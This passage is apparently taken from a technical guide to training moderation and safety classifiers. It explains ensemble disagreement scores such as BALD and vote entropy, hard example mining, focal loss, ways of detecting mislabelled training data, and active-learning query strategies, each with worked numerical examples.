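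If every member gives a message a score of 0.5, the average score has an entropy of 1 bit and so does each member's score, so BALD, the difference, is 0. If half the members give another message 0.05 and half give it 0.95, the average is still 0.5, but each member's entropy is only 0.29 bits, so BALD is 0.71 bits. The first message suggests data uncertainty, because every model that fits the data gives both classes equal probability. The second suggests model uncertainty, because the training data supports opposite answers with high confidence, and more labels should eliminate one of them. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which applied BALD to images of galaxies, describes its target as confident disagreement.

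The formula measures how much a label is expected to reduce uncertainty about which model is right. Suppose model A scores a message 0.05, model B scores it 0.95, and each is equally likely to be right. The uncertainty is then 1 bit. If a labeller marks the message as a violation, Bayes' rule raises the probability that B is right to 0.95, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty. The opposite label leaves the same amount, so either label removes 0.71 bits, which is the BALD score. If both models had scored the message 0.5, neither label would change the probability that A or B is right.

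Houlsby and colleagues used this equivalence in BALD, which needs only the current members' predictions. Calculating the gain directly would require updating the model for every candidate and every possible label, which is 20,000 updates for 10,000 messages and two classes.

The BALD score also separates the ambiguous message about the door from the one with the slang word "glimmers". If three models score the door message 0.45, 0.48 and 0.51, its BALD score is about 0.002 bits. If they score the "glimmers" message 0.10, 0.55 and 0.92, its BALD score is 0.38 bits. The entropy of the average prediction is almost 1 bit for both messages, so it barely distinguishes them.

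BALD and vote entropy can rank different inputs first for labeling. The table adds BALD scores to Argamon-Engelson and Dagan's example, which also has a green coin.

| Coin | Members' estimates of heads | Vote entropy | BALD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.55, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Blue | 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Green | 0.48, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.12 |

Vote entropy ranks the blue coin first because its prediction could go either way, while BALD ranks the green coin first because each flip would reveal more about the coin. Distinguishing a 0.45 coin from a 0.55 coin with 95% reliability takes about 270 flips, and doing so lets you predict 55% of blue flips correctly instead of 45%. Labelling a message on which labellers split almost evenly is a similarly poor use of a labelling budget.

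Vote entropy has an advantage when the system's threshold isn't 0.5, because the members' votes can use the actual threshold. If four members score a message 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, they split 2–2 on whether to block it. The message's BALD score is only 0.05 bits, because the formula doesn't include the threshold.

Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with eight other ways of choosing which points to label, using a Gaussian process classifier, for which they could approximate the score with a formula instead of sampling a committee. One artificial dataset had a block of randomly labelled points on the boundary between the classes. Ranking by the entropy of the average prediction and using committees that only counted votes both did badly on it, since neither method separates noise in the labels from uncertainty that more labels could reduce. On the real datasets,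 every other method needed more labels on average than BALD to get within 2.5% of the accuracy obtained from the full pool. The margins were often small, and the closest competitor needed a median of 1.4 extra labels. Ranking by entropy matched BALD on many real datasets, which Houlsby and colleagues attribute to low noise. Moderation data contains many disputed labels, so the difference may matter more there, but these experiments didn't test that.

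BALD scores each message by how much its label is expected to reveal about the model's parameters. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that learning about parameters is not the same as improving predictions, and that BALD takes no account of which inputs the model will have to classify. A strange message may reveal a lot about parameters that don't affect predictions on ordinary messages. BALD also scores each message separately, so the usual practice of labelling the top-scoring messages as a batch, which *BatchBALD* (2019) describes, can select many near-copies.

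### Ways to build a committee

The theory requires random draws from the models that fit the data. Developers can only approximate this, and the approximations differ in how much compute they take and in the kind of variation they produce.

The most direct approach is to train several networks separately. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan credit Matan (1995) with two versions, one that trains each member on a different subset of the data and another that starts each neural network from different random weights. Researchers now usually call the second a deep ensemble. Five members need five times as much storage and compute as one. Adding more may not help much with choosing which inputs to label, since Seung and colleagues found that perceptron committees of different sizes performed almost identically over the range they simulated. Committee size matters more for ranking live traffic, because a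 small committee leaves more ties if it only counts votes.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, which saves training and storage, but each message still has to be run several times. Dropout switches off randomly selected units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and treats each run as a committee member. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* notes that people often use BALD with Monte Carlo dropout even though the updating isn't Bayesian. The runs therefore aren't true draws from the models that fit the data, and how much they differ depends partly on the dropout rate the developer chose. Kivlichan and colleagues tried both deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout on toxic comments.

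Different prompts can make one language model act as a committee, with no training needed. Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026) did this in *General Hazard Detection* with LLaVA, a model that reads images and text. LLaVA had to decide whether a photograph complied with a safety rule, violated it or was unrelated to it. One prompt asked only for a label. The other told the model to check whether the rule applied, think before answering and give its confidence. People labelled the cases where the two answers differed or confidence was low, and the model's own answers served as labels for the rest. The team retrained the model after each round.

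| Domain | Human labels, selected | F1 | Human labels, full set | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 1,054 | 0.842 | 4,035 | 0.837 |
| Construction | 1,362 | 0.839 | 3,995 | 0.838 |
| Warehouse | 1,246 | 0.875 | 4,000 | 0.750 |

The selected labels did at least as well as the full set in all three domains, but it isn't clear how much of this came from disagreement between the prompts. Ng and colleagues also selected by low confidence, and they don't report a run with the same number of randomly chosen labels. The warehouse result is also suspicious because, as with Lewis and Gale's headlines, a method that does much worse with all the labels than with a third of them is probably not using the full set well.

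Prompts can also disagree because one of them is bad, not because the input is hard. Before any training, the short prompt was right in 44.7% of validation cases and the long one in 66.5%, so they must have disagreed in at least 21.8% of cases simply because the short prompt was worse. In the first round on traffic images, 863 of 1,500 cases went to people, compared with 38 of 1,000 in the last. The prompts took 0.56 and 1.01 seconds per case on a data-centre graphics processor, so running both on 4,000 cases takes about 1 hour 45 minutes.

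Committee members can also be different language models. *SeRe* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used five, from Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba, to find comments about security in code reviews. Each model had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned all five on the same labels and ran them on 15 batches of 3,776 comments. People labelled the comments on which the models disagreed, or a random sample of them in the early rounds. People also checked the comments that all five models called security-related, and the team discarded those that all five rejected. The process used 3,641 annotated examples. Running the finished committee on all 373,824 reviews took about 1.9 million model runs.

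### Mistakes that the whole committee shares

The weak point of every committee is that its members may make the same mistake and agree on it. For a two-way decision, the size of the problem follows from two numbers. Whenever two models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so

share of inputs on which both are wrong = average error rate − half the disagreement rate

Suppose two guard models are each wrong on 10% of messages. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 18% of messages and both be wrong on 1%. If they disagree on only 6%, both are wrong on 7%, and a reviewer who examined every disagreement would find only 30% of each model's errors. A developer can estimate the disagreement rate from unlabelled traffic and the error rate from a modest random sample of labelled messages.

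Running one model repeatedly does particularly badly on this test. Two samples from Na's reasoning guard differed in only 2.5% of text cases, so their disagreement can reveal errors in at most 1.25% of cases, no matter how many errors the guard makes.

Freund and colleagues' proof explains why agreement among models is usually trusted. It assumes that the true rule is drawn from the same distribution as the committee members, so the chance that a member is wrong equals the chance that two members disagree. The algorithm can therefore stop after a long enough run of agreement. For a target error of 1%, a 5% allowance for failure and 100 labels so far, that run is about 1,340 inputs. The result still holds if the prior is moderately wrong, though the algorithm must then examine more inputs. There is no guarantee if the prior rules out the true rule altogether. For example, five guard models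 that all fail to recognize the same slang word could agree on thousands of messages in a row and miss every violation that uses it.

Zhao and colleagues' procedure could preserve such errors. Its first 3,000 training examples were comments that all five models had classified the same way, with labels that a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, had then confirmed. A security comment that all six models missed could therefore start out with a negative label. The procedure later discarded comments that every model rejected, so annotators never saw any security comments among them. This saves a lot of work, since only about 4% of comments concern security, but it relies on at least one model recognizing each security comment.

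The final committee accepted a comment only if at least four of its five models did. On a random test set with 151 security comments, it found 64, missed 87 and raised only five false alarms, for a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.42. GPT-4o, working alone without fine-tuning, found 116 but raised 163 false alarms. It therefore found at least 52 of the 87 comments that the committee missed. Ranking by disagreement would have caught any of the 87 that received one to three votes, but Zhao and colleagues didn't report how many did.

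Many of the missed comments mixed code with ordinary language, raised security alongside other topics, or concerned rare problems specific to one project. Those features could easily cause all five models to miss the same comment. The committee's recall was much higher, at 75% and 85%, on two older datasets that other researchers had collected using security keywords. Comments with an obvious keyword are probably easier for every model, so a test set collected that way would leave out many of the comments that all five models miss.

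Choosing models from different companies should help, but five models trained on similar web text and then on the same labels are still far from independent. If the labels reflect a mistaken reading of the policy, every model will learn it.

### Does the committee really separate two kinds of uncertainty?

BALD is often interpreted as model uncertainty, and the average entropy of the members' predictions as data uncertainty. Because the two add up to the entropy of the average prediction, this division looks more exact than it is.

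Calibration alone can change the split between model and data uncertainty. For the message that half the members score 0.05 and half 0.95, applying temperature scaling with T = 2 to each member changes the scores to 0.19 and 0.81. The average stays at 0.5 and the total at 1 bit, but the supposed model uncertainty falls from 0.71 to 0.31 bits and the supposed data uncertainty rises from 0.29 to 0.69, even though neither the message nor the training data has changed. All six language models in Hu's tests needed a temperature above 2, so the effect could be larger for them.

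A low BALD score doesn't show that more labels wouldn't help. If a message contains an unfamiliar code word, the models may all score it 0.02 or all score it near 0.5. BALD is near zero in both cases, even though the uncertainty about the message comes from the kind of ignorance that *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* describes.

In the case from *Position*, two models remain that are sure of opposite answers, and BALD is at its maximum of 1 bit. That score is a sensible measure of how much the next label would reveal, because one label would decide between the models, but a poor measure of how much remains to be learned, which is only that one label.

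*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* keeps the idea of information gain but argues for measuring how much a label would reduce uncertainty about predictions on the inputs that matter, instead of about the parameters. A strange message then no longer ranks high if its label wouldn't improve those predictions. The method doesn't help with a mistake that every model in the ensemble shares, because the estimate of information gain still comes from those models.

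The best score for ranking depends on who receives the list. BALD suits labellers, because it puts the "glimmers" message far ahead of the one about the door. Reviewers of live cases need to see both messages, so the entropy of the average prediction is a better score for them.

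## Hard and mislabelled examples in the training data

Training data has labels, so a developer can rank the examples by their loss. The classifier's confident errors rank near the top, but so do examples with wrong labels. Extra training on a harassing message about a school photo would improve the classifier, but extra training on a mislabelled birthday greeting would make it worse.

### Hard negative mining

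Hard negative mining comes from object detection, where a classifier looks at many regions of a picture and decides whether each contains, say, a face. Background regions can outnumber objects by 100,000 to one, and most of them are trivially easy. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, trace the method to Sung and Poggio's work on face detection in the mid-1990s. The usual procedure has four steps:

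1. Train on all the positive examples and a small random set of negatives.
2. Run the classifier on a much larger dataset and collect its false alarms.
3. Add the false alarms to the training set as negatives.
4. Retrain.

Developers usually go through the steps only once, and there is no proof that the procedure converges. A variant for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, also drops examples that have become easy. Felzenszwalb and colleagues proved that this variant reaches the same solution as training on the entire dataset.

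If people have already marked every face in a photograph, any other detection must be a false alarm, so the method can collect false alarms without further review. Live messages have no labels, and some of the flagged ones will be real violations. Adding all the flagged messages as negatives would mislabel those violations, so somebody has to read the messages first.

Mining only false alarms can also skew the data. Suppose the training set has 80 violations and 100 harmless messages that the classifier can barely distinguish. Adding 1,000 mined false alarms of the same type reduces the share of violations among such messages from 44% to 7%. The model will learn to give all of these messages low scores and start to miss violations. Adding the violations found in the same search would keep the proportions closer to those in real traffic.

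Developers can also write hard negatives themselves. Markov and colleagues found that their classifier gave high hate scores to harmless text that mentioned certain groups. They filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which made it safe. Neither the insult nor the word "black" was then enough to predict the label. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the AUPRC for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551 on real traffic, but adding a much larger amount of synthetic text with unchecked labels made the classifier worse.

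### Online hard example mining

Neural networks learn in hundreds of thousands of small steps, each on a small batch of examples, and stopping to search the whole dataset for false alarms would slow training a lot. Shrivastava and colleagues instead search within each batch. Each step uses two images with about 4,000 candidate regions in total. The network computes the loss of every region. For each image, the algorithm takes the region with the highest loss, discards any others that mostly overlap it, and repeats this with the remaining regions until it has 64. Only the 128 selected regions update the network.

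Discarding overlapping regions matters because near-copies have similar losses and could fill the whole batch. Moderation data has the same problem when hundreds of accounts post the same text.

On VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs with 20 types of object, online mining raised mean average precision from 67.2% to 69.9%. (Average precision is roughly AUPRC for one type of object, and the mean is over the types.) On COCO, a larger and harder dataset with a stricter measure, it raised the score from 19.7% to 22.6%. Standard training without selection by loss reached 68.7% on VOC 2007 when it used batches of 2,048 regions and a higher learning rate, so selecting hard regions accounts for the last 1.2 points of the gain there. Selection also increased the time per step from 0.57 to 1.00 seconds.

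The gains were also uneven. Average precision rose from 37.8% to 46.5% for bottles but fell from 74.6% to 71.2% for aeroplanes, although aeroplanes improved slightly when the team used more training data. A safety team that tries hard example mining should therefore check each category of harm separately.

### Focal loss

Online mining ignores the easy examples completely. Focal loss keeps every example but reduces the loss of the easy ones. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, multiplied the ordinary loss by a factor that approaches zero as the model becomes more confident in the labelled class:

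focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ ln(p)

Here p is again the probability the model gave to the labelled class. With an exponent γ of 0, this is the ordinary loss. Larger exponents make the factor fall faster. The best exponent in their experiments was 2, which gives these values:

| Probability of the labelled class | Ordinary loss | Factor | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.00105 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.173 |
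| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.81 | 1.87 |
| 0.03 | 3.51 | 0.94 | 3.30 |

An example whose labelled class gets a probability of 0.1 has about 22 times the ordinary loss of one that gets 0.9, and about 1,770 times the focal loss. The difference matters most when easy examples are very common. In a batch with 1,000 examples at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the hard example contributes 2% of the total ordinary loss but 64% of the focal loss.

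These ratios exaggerate the effect on training, which depends on the slope of the loss with respect to z, the network's output before the sigmoid, rather than on the size of the loss. With ordinary loss, the magnitude of the slope is 1 − p, which is nine times as large for the hard example as for the easy one. With focal loss, the magnitudes are 1.10 and 0.0029, so the hard example's is about 380 times as large.

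Lin and colleagues used focal loss in a detector that examines about 100,000 locations per image, nearly all of them background. Average precision on COCO was 34.0 with focal loss and 31.1 with an ordinary loss weighted by class. In a larger network, average precision was 36.0 with focal loss and between 24.0 and 32.8 with online hard example mining, depending on its settings. Focal loss was less sensitive to its setting, since every exponent they report from 0.5 to 5 beat the ordinary loss by at least a point.

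"Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection" also changes how training starts. A new network normally gives both classes a probability of about 50%, so the early errors on 100,000 background locations add up to a very large loss, and a first attempt with ordinary loss failed. Starting the network with a 1% probability for objects fixed this. A classifier for very rare violations could use the same method.

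Focal loss relies on the labels being right. Statisticians often use robust losses, which reduce the influence of examples with large errors because those may be bad data. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that focal loss does the opposite. For the mislabelled birthday greeting, whose wrong label has a probability of 0.03, focal loss strengthens the pull towards that label only slightly, from 0.97 to 1.11. It has a larger effect on correctly labelled examples, which counteract that pull less. About ten similar greetings with correct labels and probabilities of 0.9 would cancel the pull of the bad one under ordinary loss, compared with about 380 under focal loss. Focal loss also changes how well calibrated the scores are, which matters if they will be used to select cases for review.

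### Forgetting events

An example's loss can change greatly during training. Almost every example has a high loss early on, but by the end a large network may have memorised even the wrong labels, so that mislabelled examples also have a low loss. Several methods therefore track each example throughout training.

*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counts forgetting events. A forgetting event occurs when the model classifies an example correctly and then gets it wrong the next time the example comes up. If the model's answers are wrong, right, wrong, right and right, the example has one forgetting event. An example that the model never gets right has no forgetting events, so the paper treats it as forgotten infinitely often to rank it among the hardest.

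"An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning" reports results for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Across five training runs, 31% of the images were never forgotten, meaning that the network never misclassified them after first classifying them correctly. The share was 92% for MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits. The study also trained new networks on CIFAR-10 after removing some of the images, starting with the least forgotten. Removing 30% made almost no difference to accuracy, and removing 35% reduced it by less than 0.2 percentage points, while removing images at random reduced it quickly.

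In another test they removed blocks of 5,000 images. The more often the network had forgotten the images in a block, the more removing it generally hurt accuracy. Removing the most forgotten images did less damage than this trend would predict, so some of them were probably doing harm.

Counting forgetting events requires a training run, which limits how much training time it can save, but that run can use a smaller, faster network. A ranking from a network that trained in two hours worked for one that took eight, and the larger network still performed close to its best when trained without 30% of the images.

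### Data maps

Forgetting events record only whether an answer was right. *Dataset Cartography* uses the probability of the labelled class after each pass through the data. Its average is the example's confidence, and its standard deviation is the example's variability. Suppose a model makes five passes over three messages:

| Message and label | Probability of the label after each pass | Confidence | Variability |
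|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greeting, "harmless" | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| "I'll be ready for him", "threat" | 0.20, 0.80, 0.35, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Birthday greeting, "harassment" | 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The paper calls these three kinds of example easy to learn, ambiguous and hard to learn. The name "ambiguous" is slightly misleading, because it describes the model's behaviour and not necessarily the text. When the team compared the map with labels from several annotators, the annotators disagreed most about examples with low confidence. Variability added little information about disagreement beyond what confidence already provided.

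The team tested the map by training RoBERTa-large, a pre-trained language model, on selected thirds of WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences that require common sense. They then evaluated the model on other WinoGrande questions and on a similar test that other researchers had written.

| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on the other test |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.7% | 86.0% |
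| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |
| Hardest-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |

A model trained on the most ambiguous third of the data did almost as well on WinoGrande as one trained on the full set, and slightly better on the other test. The gain of 1.6 points over three runs is small, but three other datasets showed a similar pattern. This is encouraging for safety classifiers, which often receive messages unlike their training data. The map doesn't reduce computation for the first training run, because drawing it requires training on the full set.

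Training only on difficult examples can also fail completely. A model trained on the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande or less did no better than chance, even after several restarts. Random subsets of the same size worked until they shrank to 1%. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous 17% with easy examples let the model learn again. It then did better on WinoGrande than a model trained on a random subset, but not on the other test.

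### Early error scores

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, looked for a score that would be available after only a few passes through the training data. They first showed that, in a single training step, removing one example can change the loss on any other example by at most an amount proportional to the size of the removed example's gradient (the adjustment it contributes to the network's weights). Removing an example with a small gradient is therefore safe, but an example with a large gradient may also have little influence, because the gradients of several examples can cancel out.

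Gradients take a lot of computation, so "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" approximates them with the error vector, which is the predicted probabilities minus the label, written as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the label is the first class, the errors are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the length of the vector is √(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.37. The EL2N score is this length averaged over several networks, ten in the paper's experiments.

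With two classes, the length is always √2 × (1 − p), so EL2N ranks examples by the average probability of their label. This makes it very similar to the confidence of a data map, except that it averages over ten networks at one early point in training instead of over all the passes of one network. Scores from a single network worked less well.

Paul and colleagues used scores from the 20th pass to remove the easiest half of CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy. They could remove less of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They report in one place that removing a quarter of it did not reduce accuracy, and in another that it reduced accuracy by 1%. Accuracy fell sharply on both datasets when they removed too much. They attribute this to keeping only the highest-error examples, which can leave out entire groups of images that the test set contains.

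The original version of *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* claimed that gradients in untrained networks could identify which examples to remove. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, found that this worked no better than removing images at random. An untrained network gives every class about the same probability, so the size of the gradient depends mostly on how large the input's values are, which for an image has little to do with how hard it is to recognise.

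Kirsch traced the original result to a software bug. The code treated step 0 as if no step had been given and loaded the latest saved version of the network, so the supposedly untrained networks had already been trained. Paul and colleagues corrected the paper, and the result for EL2N at the 20th pass held up in Kirsch's replication.

### How often the hardest examples are mislabelled

The main objection to training on hard examples is that the hardest ones often have wrong labels. Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels support this objection. When Toneva and colleagues randomised 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the images the network forgot most often were the mislabelled ones, and it either forgot each of these at least once or never learned it.

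Paul and colleagues ranked the images in CIFAR-10 by difficulty, using the EL2N score, and trained networks on different 40% slices of the ranking. Harder slices gave better accuracy up to a point, but the best slice left out the hardest 500 or so images (1% of the dataset). When the team randomised 10% of the labels, the best slice left out more of the hardest images. Leaving out the hardest images mattered less when the team kept most of the dataset.

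Real labelling errors are harder to detect than random ones. *Dataset Cartography* flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande and trained a simple detector to recognise flipped labels by the model's low confidence in them. The detector made no mistakes on a test set of flipped and unflipped examples. The researchers then ran it on the original datasets and relabelled a sample of the results themselves, without seeing the existing labels. For WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. For SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76% and 4%.

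The detector flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000 examples. If the percentages hold for the whole dataset, roughly 11,400 of the flagged examples have doubtful labels, but so do 19,400 of the examples it didn't flag. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from about two examples in a sample of 50. Still, it suggests that checking only low-confidence examples may miss many of the bad labels in a dataset.

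A correctly labelled and valuable example can also have a high loss. Paul and colleagues cite Feldman's work on examples that are the only representatives of a small group. If similar cases also turn up in use, the model has to memorise that one example to classify them correctly. The message about the school photo could be such an example. In Markov and colleagues' data, 17 of the 21 examples containing the phrase "all immigrants." were hateful. The four safe ones were probably hard for the model, but deleting them would have strengthened its tendency to treat the phrase itself as hate.

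### Confident learning

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021, is a method for finding wrong labels. It takes into account that a model may be more confident about some classes than others.

1. Divide the data into several parts, and score each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model scores examples it could have memorised.
2. For each class, calculate the average probability that the models give it on examples with that label. This average becomes the class's threshold.
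3. Flag an example if the probability of some other class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes reach their thresholds, use the most probable one.
4. Count how often each given label goes with each suspected true label, and use the counts to estimate how common each kind of mistake is.

Suppose the model's average probability of "violation" is 0.70 for messages labelled as violations, and its average probability of "harmless" is 0.95 for messages labelled harmless. If a message labelled harmless has a violation probability of 0.60, the method doesn't flag it, because 0.60 is below 0.70, although the model would classify it as a violation. The method also doesn't flag a message labelled as a violation if its violation probability is 0.10, because its probability of being harmless is 0.90, which is below 0.95. The birthday greeting has a violation probability of 0.03, so its probability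 of being harmless is 0.97 and the method flags it.

It also flags the school photo message, which has the same score and label. Automatically deleting every flagged message would remove both, and the classifier would lose an example of the type of harassment it is worst at recognising. Having people relabel the flagged messages is slower but keeps this example.

The estimates in step 4 assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. In moderation data it also depends on the example, since labellers are more likely to mislabel a coded threat than an open one. Mistakes that labellers make consistently are a worse problem, because the models learn them and predict the same wrong labels.

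### Training on one half and checking the other

Markov and colleagues used a simpler check for OpenAI's moderation classifier. They periodically split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They flagged every example whose label differed from the model's prediction, then audited a random portion of the flagged examples. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, people relabelled all the flagged examples.

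Suppose a dataset has 100,000 examples, 2,000 of them with wrong labels. The models' predictions differ from 80% of the wrong labels and 3% of the correct ones. Flagging every example where they differ selects 1,600 wrong labels and 2,940 correct ones, so 35% of the flagged labels are wrong. Reviewing those 4,540 examples and relabelling the wrong ones corrects 1,600 errors, while reviewing the same number at random would find about 91.

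If the models disagree with 4% of the correct labels instead of 3%, only 29% of the flagged labels are wrong, so the 30% rule triggers no action even though the dataset contains just as many errors. The rule's result therefore depends on the quality of the models as well as the labels. Chance also matters if the audit is small. If 35% of all flagged labels are wrong, there is more than a one-in-four chance that 30% or fewer will be wrong in an audit of 50.

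The check misses errors that both halves share. If the labellers all misread a rule, each model learns the misreading and agrees with the wrong labels in the other half. The same happens when copies of one mislabelled message fall into both halves, so developers should keep near-copies in the same half. Markov and colleagues describe the check as part of their routine, not as an experiment, so it is unclear how much it improved the classifier.

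### Relabelling on a small budget

Relabelling every suspicious example can cost too much. *Denoising Labeled Data for Comment Moderation Using Active Learning* (Pelicon, Karan and colleagues, 2024) tests ways of choosing which labels to check, using reader comments from the Croatian newspaper *24sata*. The labels were moderators' past decisions, but moderators couldn't read every comment at busy times, and those they didn't see counted as inoffensive.

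The team started with 1,700 carefully relabelled comments. In each of ten rounds, a method chose 50 more from the noisy pool, an annotator relabelled them, and the team retrained the classifier. They compared three methods:

- Monte Carlo dropout chose the comments whose scores varied most over ten runs with dropout left on.
- Variance of gradients chose the comments whose gradients varied most between saved versions of the model during training.
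- BADGE chose a varied set of comments with large gradients.

Variance of gradients produced the best classifier, even though BADGE had the highest share of wrongly labelled comments among its choices, about half. BADGE also beat the baseline of adding random comments with their original labels, but only for the first five rounds. Monte Carlo dropout did not beat that baseline.

When the team added the same difficult comments to the training data without correcting their labels, variance of gradients and BADGE no longer had a clear advantage over random selection.

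The study doesn't show how much the selection itself helped, because the random baseline kept its original labels. Relabelling 50 random comments per round might have produced some of the same gain. The test set also had only 250 comments, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

### When to keep the hard examples

*Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) found that it is better to keep the hard training examples when the initial dataset is large and the easy ones when it is small.

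Whether hard examples are more useful than easy ones can depend on how many the model has. Suppose messages are points on a plane, the true boundary between the classes is a vertical line, and the model has one example on each side. It draws its boundary halfway between the two points, at right angles to the line that connects them. If the points are easy examples, far from the true boundary at (−1, 0) and (1, 1), the model's boundary is about 27° off. If they are hard examples, close to the true boundary at (−0.01, 0) and (0.01, 1), it is about 89° off, or almost horizontal. With hundreds of hard examples along both sides, however, the model could place the line very precisely, while hundreds of easy ones would still leave a wide gap where the line could fall.

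This fits the other experiments. Networks did not need the easiest 30% or 50% of CIFAR-10, where tens of thousands of images remained. Despite extensive pre-training, RoBERTa learned nothing from the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande until some easy examples were added back.

Two systems from 2026 avoid choosing between easy and difficult examples by training on both. Zhao and colleagues' committee for security comments and Ng and colleagues' classifier for hazard photographs learned from easy examples that models had labelled and difficult ones that people had labelled. Neither result shows how much the easy examples contributed. The older pruning experiments used much smaller models than current guard models, so a developer shouldn't assume that the same percentages will apply.

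Removing easy examples also changes what a classifier's scores mean. Suppose 1,000 friendly-looking messages about family photos include two that are really harassment. The harmless messages have a low loss and the two violations a high one, so removing the easiest 90% leaves two violations among 100 messages. A model trained on what remains will overestimate the risk of such messages by a factor of ten. This may help it catch similar harassment, but the developer will have to recalibrate the scores on unpruned data. If the two labels were mistakes, the same pruning would make them ten times as influential.

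## Choosing which unlabelled inputs to label next

Ranking examples by loss requires labels, and most live messages don't have any. Active learning uses the current model to help choose which unlabelled messages people should label.

### The active learning loop

Besides the unlabelled messages, known as the pool, a developer needs a labelling budget and a rule for picking messages, which researchers call a query strategy. The loop has five steps:

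1. Label a small initial set.
2. Train a classifier on every label collected so far.
3. Run the classifier on the pool, and use the query strategy to choose a batch.
4. Have people label the batch, and add it to the training set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then train the final classifier.

Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, started with 100 labelled documents and added 100 more in each of ten rounds, so their final classifier was trained on 1,100. Random sampling is the usual baseline because it fits the same loop, with a query strategy that does not use the classifier.

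Lewis and Gale's program picked four headlines per round. Retraining a language model after every four labels would keep the labellers waiting, so developers now choose hundreds or thousands of messages at a time. The simplest query strategy is to choose the messages with the highest uncertainty scores. But the batch can contain many near-copies, the scores can be inaccurate when the model has been trained on few labels, and the rarest violations may never rank near the top.

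### Near-copies in the batch

Suppose 300 accounts post the same insult, each with a different username in it. The model scores all 300 messages between 0.49 and 0.51, so a batch of the 100 most uncertain messages could consist entirely of copies. Labelling all 100 would then teach the model about as much as labelling one. Retraining after the first label would have moved the other copies' scores away from 0.5, but the whole batch is chosen before the model is retrained.

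One remedy is to remove the copies first. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Fuxman, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that groups similar ads into clusters, has a language model review one ad from each cluster and applies its decision to the others. The system is meant to reduce the number of reviews, not to choose training data, but the same clustering step works before labelling. The clusters have to be tight because an ad for toy guns and an ad for real ones may look very similar.

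Markov and colleagues used a method that takes less compute. They grouped the selected messages by metadata (they don't specify which) and gave each group a sampling weight proportional to the square root of its size. A group with 10,000 messages then gets ten times the weight of a group with 100, instead of 100 times.

Core-set selection, which Sener and Savarese introduced in 2018, tries to cover the whole pool and ignores uncertainty. It represents each message by its embedding, a list of numbers from inside the network that is similar for similar messages. It then repeatedly picks the message farthest from its nearest labelled or already chosen neighbour. Suppose the embeddings are points on a line, with a labelled message at 0 and unlabelled ones at 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 5 and 9. The method picks 9 first, then 5, which is 4 away from 9, and then 1.2. The messages at 1.0 and 1.1 are now within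 0.2 of a chosen message, so they come last. The farthest message is often merely odd, so when nearly all traffic is harmless, core-set selection can spend most of a labelling budget on strange harmless text.

BADGE, which Pelicon and colleagues tried on newspaper comments, looks for messages that are varied and that the model is uncertain about. For each message, it computes the gradient for the network's last layer, treating the model's most likely class as the correct label. With two classes, this is roughly the message's embedding multiplied by 1 − p₁, where p₁ is the probability of the most likely class. The resulting vector's direction depends on the message's content, and the vector is longer when the model is more uncertain. If two messages have similar embeddings, one with a p₁ of 0.99 gets a vector one-fiftieth as long as one with a p₁ of 0.5.

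BADGE then adds messages to the batch one at a time, choosing each with probability proportional to the squared distance between its vector and the nearest vector already in the batch. Confident predictions have short vectors that lie close together near zero, so few of them are chosen. Two copies of an uncertain message have long but nearly identical vectors, so once one copy is in the batch, the other is very unlikely to be chosen.

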